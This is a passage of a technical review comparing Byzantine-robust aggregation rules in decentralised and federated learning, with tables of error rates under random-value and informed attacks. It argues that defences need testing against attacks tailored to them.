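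However, the devices are not entirely independent, because the same malware gives them all a common goal and method. The definition of a non-cooperating attacker in *XFED* excludes only information shared during the attack, so it allows anything built into the malware beforehand. The result still weakens the case for dismissing adaptive attacks as impractical, because attackers seem to get most of the benefit of cooperation without exchanging messages.

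These tests used server training, where a worker receives the shared model but not the other workers' updates. In DGD, each node receives its neighbours' full parameters every round, so a single corrupted node on a complete graph receives every honest vector. It may have to send its own message before the others arrive, but it can estimate the new vectors fairly well from last round's vectors and its own data. The required share of nodes is also easier to reach in a small network, since 20% of ten nodes is two machines.

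An attacker sees less on a sparse network. On a ring, for example, the dissensus attack needs the vector of a node two links away, which the Byzantine node never receives. It can work out this vector afterwards from its own message and its neighbour's old and new parameters, but only if it knows the neighbour's averaging weights and estimates the neighbour's gradient. An estimate from the Byzantine node's own data should be good only if all nodes draw their data from the same population.

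## How do defences fare against random and adaptive attacks in the same tests?

Many defences that withstand random messages fail against an attack that uses the honest nodes' values. In the clearest comparison, random messages reduced the accuracy of four defences by at most three percentage points, while an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean reduced the accuracy of three of them by between 49 and 78 points. However, random values can ruin plain averaging where a subtler attack only damages it, and they can defeat a defence that evaluates models by their loss if the nodes hold different kinds of data.

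### Six studies, three with both tests

Few studies of decentralised training test the same defence against both random and adaptive attacks. Guo and colleagues did so for UBAR, the filter that stalled on the dumbbell network. Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, did so for a method in which nodes train one after another around a ring. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), which introduced a defence called BALANCE, has the most useful figures. Three other studies tested informed attacks but not random values: He and colleagues on ClippedGossip, Gaucher and colleagues on their own clipping rule, and Yang and Ghaderi (2024) in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*.

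| Study | Nodes | Network | Data | Random values | Informed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30 honest, plus 10%, 30% or 50% faulty | random, link probability 0.4 | MNIST and CIFAR-10, even | Gaussian | one large coordinate |
| Elkordy and colleagues | 100, of which 33 faulty | ring | CIFAR-10, even or one class per node | Gaussian | one large coordinate |
| *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* | 20, of which 4 faulty | 10 neighbours each | MNIST, uneven | Gaussian | Krum, Trim and a tailored attack |
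| Yang and Ghaderi | 30, of which 5 or 10 faulty | random, link probability 0.5 | MNIST, sorted by digit | none | reversed mean, A Little Is Enough, dissensus |
| He and colleagues | 9 or 10 honest, plus 2 faulty | torus or small-world | MNIST, uneven | none | reversed mean, A Little Is Enough |
| Gaucher and colleagues | 26 honest, each with 6 faulty neighbours | two linked groups | MNIST, mildly uneven | none | the same two, dissensus, spectral heterogeneity |

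All three random tests used Gaussian values instead of uniform ones. Elkordy and colleagues chose a mean of zero, which pulls plain averaging towards zero instead of the 1/2 that uniform values on [0, 1] would give. Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1 also add more noise, because that is about three and a half times the standard deviation of the uniform values.

The defences can't be reliably ranked across rows because the share of faulty nodes ranges from a tenth to a half, the models and data splits differ, and several studies plot curves without final figures. Elkordy and colleagues also compare Basil, which uses a ring where each gradient step builds on the previous node's step, with UBAR, which uses a graph where all nodes step at once. Basil learned faster than UBAR even without an attack, so robustness explains only part of its lead of about 16 points under Gaussian messages.

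### How often does a defence pass one test and fail the other?

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* tested every attack against every rule in the same network. Each of the 20 nodes had ten neighbours, about two of them faulty on average. The nodes trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, and about 80% of each node's images came from a single digit. The table gives the error rate of the worst honest node, averaged over ten runs, for plain averaging and for four defences originally designed for training with a server.

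| Rule | No attack | Gaussian values | Krum attack | Trim attack | False labels | Corrupted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 90% | 91% | 91% | 10% | 90% |
| Krum | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 12% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 11% | 82% | 81% | 12% | 49% |
| Median | 14% | 15% | 52% | 63% | 14% | 45% |
| FLTrust | 10% | 13% | 10% | 88% | 11% | 90% |

The Krum and Trim attacks are named after the rules they were designed to defeat. FLTrust accepts a neighbour's model if it points broadly the same way as the node's own (the cosine between them is positive), then rescales it to the same length.

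All four defences passed the Gaussian test, but only Krum withstood the Trim attack. The trimmed mean and the median also failed against an attack tailored to BALANCE rather than to them, with errors of 87% and 66%. Krum's error under that attack was 14%.

Krum's success is surprising, since the A Little Is Enough and reversed-mean attacks both defeated it in training with a server. One possible reason is that a Krum node adopts a single vector, which must lie close to most of its neighbours' vectors. With two faulty neighbours out of ten, on a task as easy as MNIST, a faulty vector that close may do little harm. But Krum failed completely when the faulty nodes trained on corrupted features, so every defence in the table failed against at least one attack other than random values.

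Guo and colleagues found more failures when faulty nodes sent random values. Under UBAR, their own rule, a node shortlists the neighbours whose parameters are closest to its own, then keeps those whose models have no higher loss than its own on its current batch of training images. UBAR learned a correct model under Gaussian messages at every fault level tested. The median, Bulyan and BRIDGE did not converge reliably on CIFAR-10, and Krum failed when half the nodes were faulty. Against the attack that copies the honest values and changes one coordinate, the median and BRIDGE failed on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of nodes faulty, and every rule except UBAR failed at 50%.

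Some of the defences' poor results had causes other than the attacks. In a network of 50 nodes, none of them faulty, the median did not converge on either dataset, and Krum and BRIDGE did badly on CIFAR-10, so we can't learn much about the attacks from their results in these settings. Guo and colleagues also configured Krum and Bulyan for the largest share of faulty neighbours that each rule allows, even when the true share was 10%, which wastes information from honest neighbours.

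Across the three studies, at least seven defences passed a Gaussian test in at least one setting: Krum, the trimmed mean, the median, FLTrust, UBAR, Basil and BALANCE. The trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust then collapsed under an attack that used the honest nodes' values. The other four are less secure than this suggests. Krum failed against informed attacks elsewhere, and UBAR stayed below 40% accuracy in Yang and Ghaderi's tests with a linear classifier and digits sorted by node. BALANCE rejects random values by construction, as explained below, so its pass is weak evidence of robustness. Basil has faced only one informed attack, which its designers chose.

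UBAR and Basil also have an advantage against that attack. It hides a harmful change from rules that measure distance, but both methods test models on real images, and one very wrong weight raises the loss. An attacker who knew this would choose a different attack, such as sending a backdoored model, which behaves normally on ordinary images and so should pass a loss check.

### Can an informed attack harm plain averaging less?

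On MNIST, all the attacks on the parameters reduced plain averaging to guessing, so their effects on it can't be compared from the table. The effects differed in the same paper's test on HAR, a set of movement recordings from 30 smartphone users. Each user was a node with 15 neighbours, six of the 30 nodes were faulty, and the model was a linear classifier. Plain averaging had an error of 98% under Gaussian values, but 32% under the Krum attack and 38% under the Trim attack.

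An informed attack can harm plain averaging much less than random noise does, because its messages have to stay close to the honest ones to get past a screening rule. Plain averaging has no such rule, so staying close only weakens the attack.

The 98% error is worse than guessing, which would be wrong about 83% of the time for six activities. This is probably because the reported error is for the worst of 24 honest nodes. A linear classifier with random weights tends to give the same answer for all recordings of an activity, so it can easily get all six activities wrong.

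Plain averaging failed on MNIST under the same two attacks, so the HAR results don't show that it is fairly safe against informed attackers. Steady errors in the parameters accumulate, and the MNIST run was twice as long and used a tenth of the learning rate.

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) ran the same kinds of attack on MNIST, but trained with a server.

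| Rule | Server: no attack | Server: Gaussian | Server: Trim attack | Network: Gaussian | Network: Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 6% | 9% | 13% | 90% | 91% |
| Trimmed mean | 8% | 8% | 42% | 11% | 81% |
| Median | 7% | 33% | 58% | 15% | 63% |

The two studies differ in more than whether they use a server, so small gaps in this table are not meaningful, but the gap for plain averaging is too large to dismiss. Gaussian messages lowered its accuracy by three points with a server and by 80 points in the decentralised network. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a server's step size scales random values down, while a DGD node averages them in at full strength. With a server, plain averaging was also the most accurate of the three rules under the Trim attack, and the Krum attack did not reduce its accuracy.

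The columns for bad data also fit the theory. False labels did not harm plain averaging in the decentralised network, as Peng and colleagues would predict, because they can move a gradient only a limited distance. That limit grows with the length of the inputs, so an attacker can raise it by corrupting the features instead of the labels. Plain averaging failed completely under that attack.

### How uneven data changes the ranking

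Uneven data affects the ranking of defences more than the choice between random and informed attacks, and it does the most harm to rules that check a model's loss. Elkordy and colleagues gave each of 100 nodes images from only one class of CIFAR-10. Basil and UBAR, which had both learned under Gaussian messages when the data were even, failed completely on this uneven data.

A Basil node receives models from the ten nodes before it, tests each on a batch of its own images, and continues from the one with the lowest loss. With a third of the nodes faulty, about three of the ten models are random. If the node's images are all of cats, a random model with large weights that happens to answer "cat" for nearly everything has almost no loss. An honest node's model, which has learned something about all ten classes, has a higher loss. If a random network has roughly a one in ten chance of favouring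 the right class, at least one of the three will do so in nearly 30% of turns, and the node then discards everything the ring has learned. If the node's images were spread evenly across the classes, the same random model would be wrong about 90% of the time, and the node would not choose it.

So a defence that withstands a sophisticated attack can still fail against a crude one, and testing with random values reveals this. As a remedy, Elkordy and colleagues propose that each node anonymously share 5% of its images with the others before training. With the shared images, Basil withstood both Gaussian values and random sign flips, but UBAR remained far behind.

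UBAR also struggles without an attacker when each node has only one class. A node's own model usually has the lowest loss on its own images, so the node rejects its neighbours and ends up training alone. UBAR was the worst method under all three attacks in Yang and Ghaderi's tests, probably as much because of the sorted digits as because of the attacks.

Yang and Ghaderi's own rule handles uneven data better. Each node removes its most distant neighbours, up to a set total weight, and clips the rest. The table gives the rule's lead, in percentage points, over ClippedGossip and a geometric-median rule for a six-layer neural network on sorted MNIST.

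| Attack | Over ClippedGossip, 5 faulty | Over geometric median, 5 faulty | Over ClippedGossip, 10 faulty | Over geometric median, 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed mean | 10 | 10 | 26 | 22 |
| A Little Is Enough | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Dissensus | 13 | 14 | 35 | 26 |

The lead depends heavily on the attack. Doubling the number of faulty nodes nearly triples it under dissensus but hardly changes it under A Little Is Enough. Two of the three attacks are also very similar. In the decentralised form that Yang and Ghaderi use, the reversed mean and dissensus both send the target's own vector minus a multiple of its honest neighbours' pull, and differ only in the size of the multiple. A method that resists this direction of attack particularly well therefore does well in two of the three tests.

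None of these tests included random values, but the first stage of the rule should remove them if the weight allowed for removal covers all the faulty neighbours, because a random vector is the most distant message a node receives.

### Sparse networks and the position of the faulty nodes

On sparse networks, some defences fail only when the attacker uses the layout of the graph. Gaucher and colleagues joined two groups of 13 honest nodes, with each node linked to eight in the other group and to six faulty ones. They compared their own clipping rule with ClippedGossip and with MoNNA, which drops the most distant messages. All three learned MNIST under the attacks A Little Is Enough, reversed mean and dissensus, although the clipping rules struggled at first against A Little Is Enough. MoNNA failed only under spectral heterogeneity, an attack that pushes the two groups apart in a coordinated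 way.

Their theory allows for this result. With six faulty neighbours, the clipping rule's guarantee requires the honest network to have an algebraic connectivity of at least 14, and MoNNA's requires more than 48. The network in the test has 16, so only the clipping rule's guarantee applies. Three of the four attacks did not reveal the difference between the rules, and a random broadcast would not have done so either, because MoNNA drops distant messages.

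He and colleagues also found that results depended on the graph. On a small-world network and a torus with two attackers, ClippedGossip did best under all the attacks, followed by the geometric median. All the rules generally did better on the torus, which is better connected. Under the dissensus attack on the dumbbell graph, ClippedGossip's accuracy fell sharply as the attackers' weight rose, until averaging all the honest models gave a worse model than averaging only those on either side of the dumbbell.

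The position of the faulty nodes also matters. Gabrielli and Tolomei trained a small network on MNIST with plain averaging on six sparse graphs of 50 nodes, five of them faulty. Each faulty node trained normally, then added a fixed random vector, 64 times as long as its first model, to everything it sent. With randomly placed faulty nodes, the honest nodes lost 13 to 20 points of accuracy after 30 rounds. When they used their score to choose the positions, the drop was about 21 points on every graph. The choice of positions made the most difference on a graph with a dense core and a sparse edge, where the drop grew from 13.1 to 20.8 points.

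Each node trained on all its own images between exchanges, which probably repaired much of the harm from this huge offset, and 30 rounds is a short run. The attackers' positions made a much larger difference to a backdoor. On the same core-and-edge network, the trigger worked on 17% of marked images when the attackers' positions were random and on about 60% when they were chosen.

Most of the studies in the first table did not choose the Byzantine nodes' positions this way, so their results describe networks where those positions arise by chance more than networks where an attacker picks them, even when a very well-informed attacker writes the messages.

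### What passing a random-value test shows

Some defences, most clearly BALANCE, pass a random-value test by construction. In BALANCE, a node accepts a neighbour's model only if the distance between the two models is below a set fraction of the length of the node's own model. In the experiments, this fraction shrank from 30% to about 11% over training.

In thousands of dimensions, a vector of random values with mean zero is almost perpendicular to any model, so its distance from the receiver's model is at least that model's length, however large or small the random values are. That length is three times the limit at the start and nine times at the end. A message can get through only if it points within about 17 degrees of the receiver's model at first, and within about 6 degrees later, which random values essentially never do. For a rule that limits distance in this way, a test with random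 values can reveal a bug in the code but doesn't measure the strength of the defence.

An informed attacker can get past the limit much more easily, by sending each neighbour a model just inside it, shifted in a harmful direction. A BALANCE node gives half the weight to its own model and half to the average of the accepted ones. If two of ten accepted models are false, they can shift the node's model by up to 3% of its length in one round at the start of training, and by about 1% at the end.

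The convergence theorem does not rule out damage from this. For models like the one in the MNIST test, it bounds the average squared length of the gradient by a sum that includes a term for the false messages. With the published settings, including a learning rate of 0.0003, that term is 2,000 times the product of the maximum gradient length and the maximum model length. The theorem already assumes a maximum gradient length, so the bound adds information only if that maximum is more than 2,000 times the maximum model length. The evidence that BALANCE is robust therefore has to come from the attacks people have tried on it. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) still calls it the state of the art among methods that let nodes' models differ.

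Failing a test against random attacks is much more informative than passing one, because a rule that cannot handle random values gives no useful protection in that setting, whatever its theoretical guarantees. Plain averaging fails, as do UBAR and Basil on data sorted by class, and a trimmed mean with b set too low.

### The case for keeping it, and for attacks aimed at the defence

Generating random values adds almost no compute to an experiment, and two groups can run exactly the same test if they publish the distribution.

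Informed attacks are harder to reproduce because their strength depends on choices that papers describe briefly or not at all. Gaucher and colleagues, for example, centred each attack on the model of the node under attack instead of on the honest average, and searched for the most harmful strength. They also reused another group's code and had to correct how it set ClippedGossip's clipping threshold. Results reported for the same attack and defence may therefore come from different experiments.

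Another argument for random values is that they can represent faults as well as attacks. Elkordy and colleagues use Gaussian messages and random sign flips to represent software and hardware faults. This is a reasonable model of a node that has lost its parameters entirely, but a poor model of the hardware errors engineers have measured, which are usually small and intermittent. A better test of malfunction would also include a node that sends an untrained model and a node whose parameters are slightly wrong in every round. Plain averaging can fail when parameters are slightly wrong in every round, even though each message looks normal.

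To claim robustness against an attacker, researchers need to design an attack for the defence they are testing, rather than rely on a standard list of informed attacks. In the decentralised test, the Krum attack left Krum unharmed but destroyed the trimmed mean. MoNNA survived three well-known attacks before failing under one that exploited the graph. Against a rule with an acceptance limit, the obvious attack is to send the most harmful message the limit allows from the best positions in the network. Against a rule that checks loss, it is to send a model that does well on ordinary images and badly on chosen ones.

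The design should also account for when an attack starts. Guo and colleagues point out that a node can behave honestly at first, to get past a defence that relies on past behaviour, and send false parameters only in the last few iterations.

Accuracy alone can also hide a weakness that a tailored test would reveal. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) describes a defence with several layers, one of which drops links at random and is meant to drop suspicious links more often. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, this layer kept links to faulty nodes more often than links to honest ones. The other layers limited the damage and training still converged, so the accuracy curve did not reveal the problem. The paper found it by recording how often each kind of link survived.

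Both kinds of test usually fix who sends messages to whom, but an attacker need not follow that pattern. *Epidemic* learning methods let nodes exchange models with randomly chosen partners in each round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) points out that if nodes push their models to others, a faulty node can flood the honest ones with messages, because receivers can't control who contacts them. Random values could then do great harm by outnumbering the honest models. If nodes instead request models from partners they pick themselves, flooding no longer works, but a faulty node can still slow training by answering late.
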